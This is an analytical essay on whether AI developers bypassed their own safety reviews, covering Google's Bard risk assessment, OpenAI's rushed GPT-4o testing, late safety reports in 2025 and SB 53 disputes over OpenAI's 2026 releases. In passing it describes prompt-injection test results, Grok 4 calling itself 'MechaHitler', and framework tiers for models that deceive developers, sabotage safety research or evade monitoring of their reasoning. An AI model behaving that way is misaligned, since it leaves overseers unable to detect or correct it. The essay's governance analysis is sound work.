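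Gennai told the Times that it was not the reviewers' place to recommend for or against a launch, since Bard was only an experiment. She said that she "corrected inaccurate assumptions" and added risks that the reviewers had left out. In Business Insider's *Two Google employees tried to stop the company from launching Bard* (2023), she said she then sent the analysis to a committee of senior product, research and business leaders. The committee decided to go ahead with a limited launch. She told Bloomberg that the conditions were further training, stronger guardrails and suitable disclaimers.

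Gennai and her critics therefore agree that she changed the document. She doesn't deny in these statements that she removed the recommendation, and her view that the reviewers should not have made one suggests that she did remove it. The dispute is about whether her changes made Bard look safer than the reviewers thought it was.

Both sides could be partly right even about that. Google defined risk as the magnitude of a harm multiplied by its likelihood and frequency, so Gennai could have added several harms to the list and still produced a milder assessment by rating the reviewers' main concerns as less likely or less severe.

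The evidence for the more damaging version comes from unnamed people. In Fox Business' *How a 'code red' meeting and ChatGPT led execs to take 'shortcuts'*, an anonymous former employee makes much the same accusation, that the reviewers called the model unsafe and Gennai edited their responses. This person may have been one of the original sources. Google dismissed the account as old claims from a single former employee and said it misrepresented how the company launches AI products.

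Google told the Times that it had released Bard as a limited experiment because of the internal debates. By Google's account, then, the reviewers influenced the form of the launch but failed to stop it. Google's overview of Bard describes technical guardrails that screen the chatbot's responses before a user sees them, and trained staff who examine flagged responses. The guardrails could prevent some harm, but the staff could only help later users, since the person who had asked about scuba diving would already have the answer.

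### An override or a bypass

In an authorised override, somebody with the power to decide knows of the reviewers' objections and launches the model anyway. This may be reckless, but it isn't a bypass, because the company has carried out its review and the right person has accepted the risk.

There are good reasons to let executives override reviewers. Reviewers get blamed if they approve a product that hurts someone, but hardly anyone blames them for blocking a harmless one, so they may be too cautious. Google asked its reviewers to consider the harm of not launching a technology, such as a medical tool. Executives have the opposite bias, because they see the sales lost to a delay and may never meet the people a faulty product harms. If they override every objection, the review becomes a formality, even though each launch follows the rules.

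The decision to launch Bard was probably within Google's rules. Gennai described the senior leaders who approved it almost exactly as Google described its Advanced Technology Review Council. Bard was also the kind of product the council was meant to decide on, since Google said it would soon build generative AI into its search engine. The council did not need the reviewers' agreement. Walker's speech is a reason to doubt how freely the council's members decided, but they still had the power to make the decision.

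Gennai's claim that reviewers are not allowed to advise against an experiment is harder to accept. Google's 2022 post lists non-approval among the possible results of a review and makes no exception for experiments, although the company may have had an unpublished internal rule. Employees told Bloomberg that Google's leaders thought calling new products "experiments" might lead the public to forgive their shortcomings. As with ChatGPT's "research preview", the people who wanted to launch the product also chose the label that was supposed to justify a lighter review.

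Gennai would have a better argument if she said that assessing a risk and deciding whether to accept it are different jobs. Governments often separate them, as when a scientist estimates how many people a pesticide will make ill and an official decides whether to ban it. Google could sensibly have told its reviewers to describe Bard's dangers and leave the decision to the council. But the council would then have depended entirely on that description, so Gennai would have had to pass on the reviewers' estimates unchanged or mark her changes. The Times's sources say she toned the estimates down.

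The most important question is therefore whether the senior leaders knew that two reviewers wanted to stop the launch, and none of the published accounts describes what the leaders read or heard. If they knew, they overrode the reviewers, as they were authorised to do. Otherwise, they approved Bard on the basis of a misleading document, which is closer to the complaint that Altman misreported the Deployment Safety Board's decisions to OpenAI's directors than to a skipped review.

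Google has since stated, in its *AI Principles Progress Update 2023* (2023), that it conducts AI Principles reviews "for all generative AI projects". It counted more than 500 reviews that year, over twice as many as the year before. A product like Bard would now clearly get a review, but this doesn't establish who may edit one. The team that did the reviewing, Responsible Innovation, has also changed. According to OODA Loop's summary of a WIRED report, it lost its leader and Google began to restructure it, while a spokesperson said its work would continue in a stronger form.

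### One week for GPT-4o

The complaint about GPT-4o is that OpenAI's reviewers had too little time to reach their conclusions. Nobody is reported to have changed those conclusions. In December 2023, OpenAI published its Preparedness Framework, a set of rules for testing models for catastrophic risks. GPT-4o was the company's first big chance to apply it, according to a Washington Post article carried by Sun Journal. Testers compressed the evaluations into one week, although some employees complained.

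Three people told the Post that members of the safety team felt pressure to hurry to meet OpenAI's May launch date. The Decoder's *OpenAI reportedly "squeezed" through safety testing for GPT-4 Omni* quotes one of them as saying, "We basically failed at the process." According to the opening of the Post's article, which LeadingAge Ohio reproduces, OpenAI invited employees to a party for the product at one of its San Francisco offices before the testing began.

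The party is fairly weak evidence, because companies plan celebrations in advance and can cancel them. The evidence would be stronger if a manager had told the testers that the date could not move whatever they found. The complaints about the schedule are better evidence than the party, since they came from people who knew the work.

OpenAI spokesperson Lindsey Held said that the company "didn't cut corners on our safety process", though she acknowledged that the launch had been "stressful" for employees, according to Futurism's *We basically failed at the process*. An unnamed member of the preparedness team also said that there had been enough time. But in the Washington Examiner's *OpenAI crunched safety testing in one week*, a representative of the same team, possibly the same person, admits that the schedule was squeezed and says that the team was "rethinking our whole way of doing it".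 Both sides accept that the testers were rushed, but they disagree about whether the work suffered.

Jan Leike, a senior OpenAI employee, resigned within days of GPT-4o's launch and wrote on X that safety culture and processes had "taken a backseat". He was criticizing the company's priorities in general, so his statement does not show that anyone skipped a test of the model.

### What testers can do in a week

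Some safety tests are quick. A computer can put thousands of questions about chemistry or hacking to a model overnight and mark the answers. Tests with people take longer. To find out whether a model helps someone make a dangerous virus, testers might recruit biologists, give half of them access to the model and compare how far each group gets.

According to the Post, the framework called for human evaluators, including biologists with doctorates, and for outside auditors if the risks were high enough. A model that scored low on the quick tests might therefore not need the slow ones, and a week could be enough. Many employees expected GPT-4o to pass.

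Rushed testing can produce a low score. Testers often need several attempts to find the instructions and tools that get a model's best performance. If they run out of time, they may conclude that the model cannot do something a patient user could get it to do. The developer may then skip the slower tests that might have corrected the score because the score was low.

GPT-4o's week of testing isn't directly comparable to the six months that outside experts spent on GPT-4, because the week refers to the new tests for catastrophic risks. OpenAI had done other safety work on GPT-4o and, according to OpenAI's *GPT‑4o System Card* (2024), built on its evaluations of GPT-4 and GPT-4V, a version of GPT-4 that accepts images. Testers can also save time by examining a nearly finished version of a model, which is reasonable if the results are so far below the danger level that the last stage of training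 is unlikely to raise them to that level.

### Whether OpenAI met its own standard

OpenAI's framework rated models low, medium, high or critical. The company could release a model only if it scored medium or below after it added safeguards, though it could continue developing one that scored high. OpenAI's executives decided whether to release a model after the advisory group had reviewed the safety reports.

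These requirements cover the score and who decides. They don't set a minimum number of days for testing or require that testers feel they had enough time. When OpenAI launched GPT-4o, it said the model did not score above medium. If the testers had properly reached that rating by then, and the advisory group and the executives had done their parts, the launch met the standard despite the rush.

The launch would have been a bypass if a required test was still unfinished on 13 May, or if the executives had decided before the advisory group reviewed the results. "We basically failed at the process" might mean that something like this happened, or that the team completed every step but did some of them badly. In the published accounts, the speaker does not identify a step that OpenAI missed, so the evidence so far supports the claim that testing was rushed, but not that the review was bypassed.

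OpenAI published the system card on 8 August 2024, 87 days after the launch. Until then, outsiders had to take the company's word for the rating and could not judge whether a week's work supported it. The delay does not prove that the tests were late, because writing up results takes time. Late publication is a separate failing that became more common in 2025.

Nobody outside OpenAI was in a good position to check its testing. When the Post asked about it, White House spokeswoman Robyn Patterson referred to leading companies' voluntary commitments on independent testing and transparency, and said the president expected the companies to keep them. Because the commitments were voluntary, they gave the government little power to demand OpenAI's test schedule or delay a launch.

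### Drafts of the assessment and a dated test plan

For Bard, an investigator would need every version of the risk assessment, with a record of who wrote or changed each part and when. If the reviewers used Google Docs, the version history should show what Gennai deleted and added. The investigator could then compare the reviewers' last draft with the paper sent to the senior leaders. If the paper still contained the recommendation, or the minutes show that someone mentioned it, the leaders knowingly overrode it.

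The former employee who spoke to Fox Business said that Google assigned its reviews through an online form with no alerts or automatic deadlines, rather than a ticketing system. A ticketing system normally records each handover, but a form may keep only what someone typed into it at the start. If so, the investigator would have to reconstruct the handover from emails and calendar entries. Google could have avoided the dispute by letting Gennai add a signed opinion below the reviewers' text but not change the text itself.

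In OpenAI's case, an investigator would ask for a test plan written before testing began. It should list each test, the version of GPT-4o it applied to, how long the testers expected to need, and which results would lead to further tests. The investigator would compare the plan with the date each test finished and the date of the decision to launch. If, for example, the plan allowed a month and the testers had a week, the investigator could see which tests they shortened or dropped and ask who agreed to that. If the plan allowed only a week from the start, the critics' complaint is with whoever wrote it. If any required result is dated after the launch decision, OpenAI decided to release the model before its review was complete.

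## Models released before their safety reports, 2025

Several similar cases followed OpenAI's 87-day delay in publishing GPT-4o's system card. Between February and July 2025, OpenAI, Google and xAI released four models or products without a published safety report. Critics accused all three companies of breaking promises, but their complaints were about publication. There is no evidence that any of the four was released without internal approval.

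| Release | Date offered to the public | First safety results published | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's deep research | 2 February | System card, 25 February | 23 days |
| Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro | 25 March | Model card, 16 April | 22 days |
| OpenAI's GPT-4.1 | 14 April | Scores on a website, 14 May; no system card planned | 30 days |
| xAI's Grok 4 | 9 July | None by 17 July; model card later | More than 8 days |

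### Four launches

Deep research is a ChatGPT tool that searches the web for up to half an hour and then writes a report. It ran on an early version of o3, which OpenAI had not yet released. OpenAI's *Introducing deep research* (2025) announced the tool on 2 February for subscribers to the $200-a-month Pro plan. The next day, OpenAI added a note saying that it had carried out safety tests and "governance reviews" on the underlying model, had rated it Medium risk, and would publish a system card when it gave access to subscribers on the cheaper Plus plan. Willison (2025), a software developer who writes about language models, noted that the card and the Plus launch came on the same day.

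Pro users had been using OpenAI's deep research for more than three weeks before the company published the *Deep Research System Card* (2025). The card covers prompt injection, an attack in which a web page contains malicious instructions and the model follows them. In one test with images, the attack worked in five of 27 attempts before OpenAI added protections and in one of 38 afterwards. The card also warns that the tool makes it easier to collect scattered personal information about someone.

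Google released the first version of Gemini 2.5 Pro, "Experimental (03-25)", on 25 March 2025. The company claimed that the model led common benchmarks "by meaningful margins", Nolan and Kahn (2025) reported in *Google's latest AI model is missing a key safety report*. A spokesperson told them on 2 April that a report was "forthcoming", and two weeks later Google published the six-page *Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview Model Card* (2025). Kevin Bankston, an AI governance adviser at the Center for Democracy and Technology, called the documentation "meager", Fortune reported. Google updated the card on 27 June, 94 days after the model's release, and referred readers to a longer technical report.

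OpenAI released GPT-4.1 to developers through its API on 14 April. OpenAI never gave the model a system card of its own, but a month later it added the model to ChatGPT and published some of the model's scores in a new *Safety evaluations hub* (2025). The hub covered disallowed content, jailbreaks, factual errors and whether a model prioritizes the right instructions, but not whether a model could help someone build a weapon.

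GPT-4.1 may also have reached outsiders before its official launch date. Willison reported that it was the same model as Quasar, a "stealth" model that had been available for two weeks on OpenRouter, a service that offers many companies' models. The first safety scores came about six weeks after Quasar appeared there. Quasar's users could not have looked for a safety report, because OpenAI had not confirmed that the model was its own.

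Musk presented Grok 4 in a livestream late on 9 July (Axios, *xAI debuts Grok 4*, 2025). Eight days later, *Elon Musk released xAI's Grok 4 without any safety reports* (Nolan, 2025) reported that xAI had not answered questions about whether a system card existed. The company later published its first model card and a safety framework. *xAI's new safety framework is dreadful*, a LessWrong post, argued that the framework would do very little to reduce risk.

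### What the companies had promised

In July 2023, seven companies, including Google and OpenAI but not xAI, made voluntary commitments at the White House. They promised to publish reports on major new public models, covering safety evaluations, significant limitations and the results of adversarial tests.

The White House's *Ensuring Safe Secure and Trustworthy AI* (2023) limited the promise to models "overall more powerful than the current industry frontier". "Current" could mean July 2023 or the day of each release. The text gives GPT-4, Claude 2 and PaLM 2 as examples of the frontier, which suggests July 2023. CNAS (2023), a think tank, read it that way at the time and concluded that the commitments covered only models more capable than GPT-4. Nolan and Kahn instead compare each model with the state of the art when it was released.

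Whether OpenAI owed a report for GPT-4.1 depends on whether the threshold was fixed in 2023 or moves with the industry. OpenAI said the model beat GPT-4o, a successor to GPT-4, "across the board", so it owed a report under a fixed threshold but probably not under a moving one. Gemini 2.5 Pro was covered under either reading if Google's claims about it were right. Deep research probably was too, since OpenAI reported record scores for it, although it used web browsing to get them.

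xAI also signed the commitments made at the AI summit in Seoul in May 2024. The signatories agreed to report publicly on their models' capabilities, limitations and appropriate uses, and to "provide public transparency" about how they assess risks. They could withhold details if publishing them would do harm out of proportion to the benefit to society, by increasing risk or revealing sensitive commercial information. They also agreed to explain how, "if at all", outsiders such as governments take part in assessing risks. Google had accepted similar wording on capabilities and limitations in a G7 code of conduct in October 2023.

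Neither the White House nor the Seoul commitments set a deadline for a safety report, so a company that publishes one three weeks after releasing a model can argue that it has kept its word. Critics can reply that the report is supposed to help people decide whether and how to use the model, and many will have decided by then. The critics are right about the report's purpose, but the wording of the commitments supports the companies. That wording does not help a company that publishes nothing about its risk assessments, as was the case with xAI and Grok 4 when Nolan wrote about the model.

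The companies had made more specific promises. In a 2024 list of its safety practices, OpenAI wrote that it tests models internally and externally before release, with no exception for models behind the frontier. xAI had set itself a deadline for a safety report and missed it, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI just published a new safety report on AI development*, which appeared two months before Grok 4.

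### "Experimental", "limited" and "not a frontier model"

Google's defence depended on the stage of release. In *Experts say Gemini 2.5 safety report is too thin*, Gülen (2025) explains that Google, unlike its rivals, published technical reports only for models it considered past the experimental stage. In the April card, Google said the detailed report would follow once the whole 2.5 series was generally available. Waiting has a practical advantage because experimental models change quickly. Google's *Gemini 2.5 Pro Model Card* (2025) lists an experimental version from March, a preview from May and the final release, so a long report on the March version would soon have been out of date.

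But the public could already use the experimental version, and the label did not protect them. Google had also used the word "experimental" to justify a lighter review of Bard. The label also makes it hard to agree on how late a report was. *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of ‘breach of trust’* (Nolan, 2025) says the longer report came months after the release of the "full version", but Google counts the March model as an experiment preceding the full version.

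*We're in Deep Research*, a blog post, summarises OpenAI's position on deep research as "this is a limited release and doesn't really count". Its author suspected that OpenAI had hurried because of R1, a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, but admitted that this was unconfirmed. Access was indeed limited. Pro users could make 100 queries a month, and users in Britain, Switzerland and the European Economic Area had to wait three days longer than others. These limits reduce the damage from an ordinary fault, but someone who wanted to misuse the tool could still pay the $200 for access.

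OpenAI spokesperson Shaokyi Amdo said GPT-4.1 would not get a separate system card because it was "not a frontier model", according to TechCrunch's *OpenAI ships GPT-4.1 without a safety report* (2025). The launch figures in OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑4.1 in the API* mostly support that description. GPT-4.1 scored 66.3% on a set of difficult science questions, against 75.7% for the older o1, and 48.1% on a mathematics competition, against 87.3% for o3-mini. But it beat both models on SWE-bench Verified, a test of software engineering, with 54.6% against 41.0% for o1 and 49.3% for o3-mini.

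A model that is behind the frontier overall can still bring new risks in the one area where it leads, and it can be less safe than its predecessor in ordinary use. CyberScoop reported that researchers at SplxAI, which tests AI systems for security flaws, needed four to five hours to write instructions that made GPT-4.1 behave well. Jurinčić of SplxAI warned that most businesses would reuse the instructions they had written for the older model and take on any new vulnerabilities as a result. He saw less difference than OpenAI did between models that need frontier safety testing and models that don't.

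Johannes Heidecke, OpenAI's head of safety systems, again defended the decision to release GPT-4.1 without a safety report in May. He wrote that the model introduced no new ways of interacting with it and did not surpass o3 in intelligence, so the safety considerations, "while substantial", were different from those for frontier models (Windows Central). This is a reasonable argument for a shorter report but a weaker one for publishing none, given that he called the considerations substantial. OpenAI had said in April that GPT-4.1 would be available only through the API, but by the time Heidecke wrote, it was reaching paying ChatGPT users. An internal approval for release to developers would not necessarily have covered them.

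xAI is not reported to have offered any such argument. The nearest thing to a reply came from Dan Hendrycks, a director of the Center for AI Safety who advises the company. He denied that xAI had done no safety testing and said it had run "dangerous capability evals" on Grok 4, but he gave no results. Hendrycks may well have known what was done. His statement is still a short post from a paid or unpaid adviser, and it doesn't tell anyone which version xAI tested or whether the tests ended before 9 July.

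### The lawmakers' letter and the rival researchers

In August 2025, the campaign group PauseAI published an open letter about Gemini 2.5 Pro signed by 60 British lawmakers. The lawmakers called Google's delay in publishing the safety report "a troubling breach of trust with governments and the public" and complained that the model card had no substantive detail about external evaluations. Google DeepMind replied that it was fulfilling its public commitments and that the UK's AI Security Institute and other outside testers had checked Gemini 2.5.

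In April, the company did not answer when Nolan and Kahn asked whether the institute had evaluated the model. Its August statement described such checks as part of its development process but gave no dates, so the evaluation could have taken place before or after the March launch.

The signatories asked Google to define deployment as the moment a model becomes publicly accessible, to publish safety reports on a set timeline, and to name the outside testers and say exactly when they tested. If the Seoul commitments had included that definition and a timeline, the argument over the word "experimental" would have been short. The signatories therefore conceded, unintentionally, that the existing commitments were too loose to settle whether Google had broken them.

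xAI's critics included people who do similar work at its competitors. Samuel Marks, a safety researcher at Anthropic, called the release of Grok 4 without documentation "reckless" and wondered what tests xAI had run and whether it had run them properly. Boaz Barak of OpenAI pointed out that Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and even DeepSeek customarily publish system or model cards, according to Futurism. Both men had an interest in making a rival look bad, and Barak's own employer had declined to publish a card for GPT-4.1 three months earlier. But anyone could check their main point, and xAI did not dispute it.

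### Why a missing report does not prove a missing review

As with GPT-4o, a late report may mean only that staff needed time to write up a finished review. Lawyers may then want to remove details that would help an attacker, and a communications team may want to wait for a bigger launch. A company can also decide that a model doesn't merit a public report, as OpenAI did with GPT-4.1, and still review it internally.

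From outside, a model released before its safety report looks the same as one that nobody reviewed. Transformer's *Google breaks its promises* said that without a model card, "we have no idea" whether Google had done any safety evaluations. Windows Central went further, writing that OpenAI had been criticized for not allowing enough time for GPT-4.1's safety processes, when the known problem was a missing safety report.

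A missing safety report is some evidence that a company skipped its review, because a company that did no review will always be late, while one that did will often publish on time. The strength of this evidence depends on how often reviewed models are released without a report. OpenAI and Google both said they had tested their models before release, and both later published results. If their statements were true, late reports on tested models were common in 2025, and lateness alone is weak evidence that no review took place.

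Reports that arrive later don't fully settle the question either. The deep research card states that OpenAI did its safety testing and governance reviews before it gave Pro users access, and did "further human probing and automated testing for select risks" before it widened the release. The card gives no dates for its prompt-injection tests, so a reader can't tell whether OpenAI had those results on 2 February or got them during the following three weeks. The second round may have been ordinary caution between launch stages, or it may have filled a gap in the first.

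A Google spokesperson initially said that the company had conducted "assurance evaluations" before releasing Gemini 2.5 Pro, but this doesn't establish that somebody with authority reviewed the results and approved the March version. According to the AI Agent Index, a database of AI agents and their safety documentation, Google concluded in later reports that the model had not crossed the company's thresholds for autonomy or for the kind of reasoning a deceptive model would need. That finding doesn't show whether Google ran the tests before the March release or afterward.

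After Grok 4 launched, users asked for its surname, and it searched the web, found a viral joke about an earlier version and called itself "MechaHitler". When they asked for its opinion, it sometimes looked up Musk's. xAI said that it investigated immediately and changed the model's instructions. A tester could have found the first fault with one short question, which suggests that xAI had not tested ordinary conversation thoroughly. But tests for dangerous capabilities, the kind Hendrycks mentioned, would probably have missed it, so xAI may have done a narrow review or none at all.

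### What the developers do in 2026

OpenAI now publishes system cards for some models that are not its most advanced. The *GPT-5.5 Instant System Card* (4 May 2026) covers a model built for quick everyday answers and includes results on disallowed content, jailbreaks, prompt injection and health questions. OpenAI might have released such a model without a card under the argument it made for GPT-4.1. OpenAI removed GPT-4.1 from ChatGPT on 13 February 2026, but its *Model Release Notes* announced no change to the model's API availability at that time.

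Google DeepMind lists its model cards on one public page, *Model cards*, with a date beside each, which makes a missing card easier to notice. The dates are less useful for measuring delays because they show when Google last updated a card. Gemma 1, Gemma 2 and several related models are all dated 25 February 2025, though Google did not release them all at the same time. Google notes in a footnote that it released Gemini 2.0 Pro "as an experimental model only", so it still draws the distinction between experimental and other releases that was behind the 2025 dispute. California's frontier AI law now requires some of these reports.

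### An approval disclosed on launch day

A developer that needs more time for a full system card could still publish the main details of its approval record on launch day, along with a list of the tests still under way and a date for the full report. This information would fit on half a page and would not help anyone build a weapon.

OpenAI came fairly close with deep research. Its note of 3 February named the underlying model, gave the risk rating and tied the system card to a definite event. But OpenAI published the note a day after launch and left out when the approval was given and who was responsible for it. If it had included these details, a reader could have confirmed that the company claimed an approval from before 2 February, and an investigator could later have compared that claim with the internal document.

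A company that wants to keep its approval record private could publish a fingerprint of the file at launch, calculated the same way as one for a model's weights. If a regulator asked for the record a year later, a matching fingerprint would prove that it had existed on launch day and that nobody had changed it since, though not that the reviewers had done good work.

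## OpenAI's 2026 releases and California's frontier AI law

The companies that published safety reports late in 2025 had made voluntary promises with no deadline. California has since set a deadline through its Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, usually called SB 53. The law took effect in January 2026 and requires the largest developers to follow the safety frameworks they publish. In February 2026 and again in September, the Midas Project, a nonprofit that monitors AI companies, accused OpenAI of breaking the law. OpenAI denies both accusations.

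The February complaint concerns a safeguard that OpenAI thought its rules did not require. The September complaint concerns risk ratings missing from three system cards. It matters more here because a missing rating could mean that OpenAI launched a model without completing a legally required review.

### What SB 53 requires

The law applies to models that took more than 10^26 computing operations to train, including any later fine-tuning, according to the text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025). Its strictest duties apply to developers that, together with their affiliates, had revenues above $500 million in the previous calendar year. These developers must publish a framework on their websites describing how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks. A risk is catastrophic if, in a single incident, a model could contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people,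 or to more than $1 billion in property damage, by giving expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading its developer's or user's control.

SB 53 requires a developer's framework to describe how the company reviews its risk assessments and safeguards "as part of the decision to deploy", and the company has to comply with what it wrote. The law does not specify which tests to run or require the state's permission to launch a model. A developer that launched without a safety committee review would break the law if its framework had promised one, even if the model proved harmless, but might not if its framework had promised less.

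This is the main weakness of the law, because it gives companies a reason to write vague frameworks. Tyler Johnston, who founded the Midas Project, has complained about "how low the floor SB 53 sets is". The legislature knew it was asking for little, since Assembly staff had described the bill in a committee analysis as "very light-touch" and much narrower than SB 1047, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024. The case for the lighter law is that companies can update their own rules as models change, whereas a list of tests in a statute would soon be out of date.

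The deadline for publication is much firmer. A developer must publish a transparency report before or when it deploys a new or substantially modified frontier model. A large developer's report must summarise the risk assessments it carried out under its framework, their results and the role of outside evaluators. A system card can serve as the report if it contains this information. A three-week delay like the one for OpenAI's deep research would now be a breach for a covered model.

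The law defines "deploying" a model as making it available to a third party for use, unless the primary purpose is to develop or evaluate it. A public product therefore still counts as deployed if the company calls it "experimental", although the company could argue that a small trial was mainly an evaluation.

Developers can change their frameworks, but they must publish any material change and a justification within 30 days. They may remove trade secrets and security details from what they publish, but Public.Law's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.12* requires them to describe what they removed and why, as far as they safely can, and to keep the complete text for five years. The same section bans materially false or misleading statements about a developer's compliance with its framework, except for reasonable statements made in good faith.

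### Whistleblowers and penalties

SB 53 protects employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. A developer may not punish them for reporting a breach of the law or a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, or use a contract to prevent such reports. They can report to the attorney general, a federal authority, their managers or a colleague with the power to investigate. If an employee shows that a report contributed to a punishment, the employer must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have acted the same way without the report.

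These protections do not cover a safety researcher who goes to a newspaper, as Kokotajlo did in 2024, or a Bing engineer with no safety duties who notices an unapproved test. Such people may have rights under California's older whistleblower law, which SB 53 leaves in place.

A large developer must also let these employees report problems anonymously inside the company, and send each of them monthly updates on any investigation. It must share the reports with its officers and directors at least once a quarter, but need not share a report with anyone the report accuses of wrongdoing. If Altman misreported the Deployment Safety Board's decisions, a system like this could have let an employee who knew alert OpenAI's outside directors anonymously in 2022.

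Only the attorney general can sue for penalties under SB 53, so the Midas Project can accuse OpenAI of violations but cannot seek penalties in court. A court can impose up to $1 million per violation, depending on how serious it is. For a company at the revenue threshold, that maximum is 0.2% of annual revenue. The law has no rule for counting violations, so a launch with three missing assessments might count as one violation or three.

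### GPT-5.3-Codex and a disputed safeguard

OpenAI launched GPT-5.3-Codex, a model for writing software, in early February 2026. OpenAI wrote in the model's system card that this was the first launch it was treating as High in cybersecurity under its Preparedness Framework, "activating the associated safeguards". The company applied the rating without definitive evidence that the model had reached that level.

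*OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the framework requires special safeguards for models with high cybersecurity risk. These are meant to prevent misalignment, such as a model deceiving its developers, sabotaging safety research or hiding its abilities. The Midas Project said OpenAI did not appear to have put the safeguards in place before the launch.

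OpenAI replied that the Midas Project had misread the framework, but conceded that the framework's wording was "ambiguous". OpenAI said a model needs the extra safeguards only when high cyber risk occurs "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for extended periods. The company had explained this in the system card. It said that GPT-5.3-Codex had shown no such autonomy in tests, and that its Safety Advisory Group agreed.

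Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, read the documents and wrote that the rule "doesn't look ambiguous to me". But even if OpenAI's reading is right, its answer is open to question. The company admits it has no definitive test for long-range autonomy and relies on indirect measures. The Midas Project pointed out that an earlier, less advanced OpenAI model had already led benchmarks for completing tasks autonomously. OpenAI assumed the higher risk for cybersecurity without proof, but not for autonomy. If it had, it would have needed the safeguards even under its own reading of the rule.

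The timing of the explanation also counts against OpenAI. SB 53 would have allowed the company to amend its framework openly, with a justification, but OpenAI published what it called a clarification in the system card released with the model. An investigator would have to decide what the framework meant before the clarification. The framework's ambiguity might help OpenAI if the state accused it of making a misleading statement, because good faith can be a defence to that charge, but the law provides no similar defence for failing to follow a framework.

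Even if the Midas Project is right, OpenAI probably didn't bypass its internal safety review. The company said the model "completed our full testing and governance process", and nobody has produced evidence that it didn't. It is more likely that the reviewers applied the wrong condition.

It is also unclear whether the safeguard related to the launch. When experts raised the issue again in July, Fortune (2026) described the safeguard as one for "large-scale internal deployment", meaning use by OpenAI's own staff and systems. If that is right, any lapse could have begun before outsiders had the model. It could still matter under SB 53, which requires frameworks to cover extensive internal use.

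The attorney general's office told Nolan that it was committed to enforcing the state's laws, but would not confirm or deny that it was investigating.

### The Frontier Governance Framework

OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* (2026), published in May and unrelated to Microsoft's document of the same name, is its designated framework under SB 53. It also serves as a public summary of OpenAI's safety rules for the European Union's code of practice on general-purpose AI. The older Preparedness Framework remains in force alongside it. OpenAI wrote in its announcement that the new document applies relevant parts of the older one to specific regulatory obligations.

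The framework covers four categories of risk: cyber offense; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons; harmful manipulation; and loss of control. OpenAI defines three tiers of ability for each category except harmful manipulation, which has none. The Preparedness Framework has its own categories, and OpenAI rated GPT-5.3-Codex in three of them: biology, cybersecurity and AI self-improvement.

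| Category | What a model in the highest tier can do | Nearest Preparedness heading |
|---|---|---|
| Cyber offense | Find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended systems without human help, or plan and carry out new kinds of attack | Cybersecurity |
| CBRN | Help an expert develop a dangerous new threat, or complete the making of a biological one through connected equipment | Biology, in part |
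| Harmful manipulation | No tiers defined | None of the three |
| Loss of control | Outperform leading experts on most complex projects and evade human control without reliable detection | AI self-improvement, in part |

The tiers for loss of control combine skill with stealth. A Tier 1 model can reliably complete complex tasks but is less able than a human expert, and it deceives people only in narrow situations after heavy prompting. A Tier 2 model is broadly as good as an expert on long projects and can reliably evade several methods of detection, including monitoring of its written reasoning. A Tier 3 model is better than the best experts, and monitoring can't reliably rule out that it is escaping control. A model can be hard to rate if its skill and stealth fit different tiers, for example if it is excellent at engineering but bad at hiding what it does.

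### Three system cards without tiers

The September accusation concerns the GPT-5.6 preview, launched in June; GPT-5.6, launched in July; and GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's most advanced model, launched on 3 September. *OpenAI may have violated California's AI safety law with latest model releases* (Forlini and Nolan, 2026) reports that none of the three system cards gives a tier in any category or has a section corresponding to one. The Midas Project counts at least three violations of SB 53.

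OpenAI said it was "confident" in its compliance and that the Preparedness Framework "remains the foundation" of how it manages the most serious risks. It said the new framework explains how its practices meet specific legal requirements. In the statements Forlini reports, OpenAI does not say whether anyone assigned the tiers.

The framework's wording is weaker than the promise Forlini describes, which is to give each new model a tier in all four categories. Harmful manipulation has no tiers, so OpenAI could not have assigned one. For the other categories, OpenAI writes that it uses tiers "where appropriate and practicable", and it calls most of the loss-of-control scale "exploratory". OpenAI promises to publish details of its assessments "in system cards or in other reporting", so a system card without tiers does not by itself break the framework.

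Other passages are less flexible. OpenAI says that it "currently" estimates the severity and probability of harm from CBRN weapons, cyber offense and loss of control. It also says that models undergo evaluations before deployment for signs that they may have reached a new tier, and that it reviews the tiers in each category when deciding whether to accept the remaining risk. A reader would reasonably expect someone at OpenAI to have considered a loss-of-control tier for Astra before launch.

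SB 53 also requires more disclosure than the framework does. A large developer must publish a summary of the results of the assessments it carried out under its framework. If an assessment resulted in a tier, the summary would probably have to state the tier or describe the finding in other words.

There may be fewer than three violations even if the Midas Project is right about the tiers. The preview was not a deployment under the law if it went only to people whose main purpose was to evaluate it. OpenAI might also argue that the July release of GPT-5.6 needed no new report if the model was much the same as its preview. Neither argument would apply to Astra.

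### Why the tiers might be missing

OpenAI may not have assessed the models against the tiers at all, though this is hard to believe for cyber offense. In August, before the launch, Fortune (2026) reported that Astra had reached a critical threshold for cyberattacks and that OpenAI had paused some internal work on the model until it had stronger security. OpenAI had clearly assessed the danger in some form by then.

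An omission is much more plausible for loss of control. The Midas Project says the Preparedness Framework contains no assessment for that risk, so staff who worked only from that older document might never have made one. OpenAI had published an exploratory scale for the risk only months earlier and said then that it was already estimating the risk, which would weaken any defense that the scale was not yet practicable to use. If OpenAI launched Astra without the loss-of-control assessment its framework required, the launch was a bypass, regardless of what its reviewers had concluded about cybersecurity.

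Alternatively, OpenAI may have assigned the tiers but not published them. The framework refers to a "Safety and Security Model Report" for each covered model, which may contain ratings that are not in the system card. Under European rules, developers send such reports to the EU's AI Office and need not publish them in full. But OpenAI writes that the same report is its transparency report under California law, and SB 53 requires developers to post their transparency reports on their websites. Keeping the tiers private could breach that duty, unless the law allowed OpenAI to remove them, but it would not be a bypass.

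Finally, OpenAI may have done the assessments under the Preparedness Framework's headings, which is the most natural reading of its reply to Forlini. Forlini reports that OpenAI rated Astra "critical" for cybersecurity, meaning that it can carry out advanced cyberattacks autonomously. That is very close to Tier 3 for cyber offense. An outsider could quickly convert one rating to the other, and it would be harsh to fine a company for using the wrong label.

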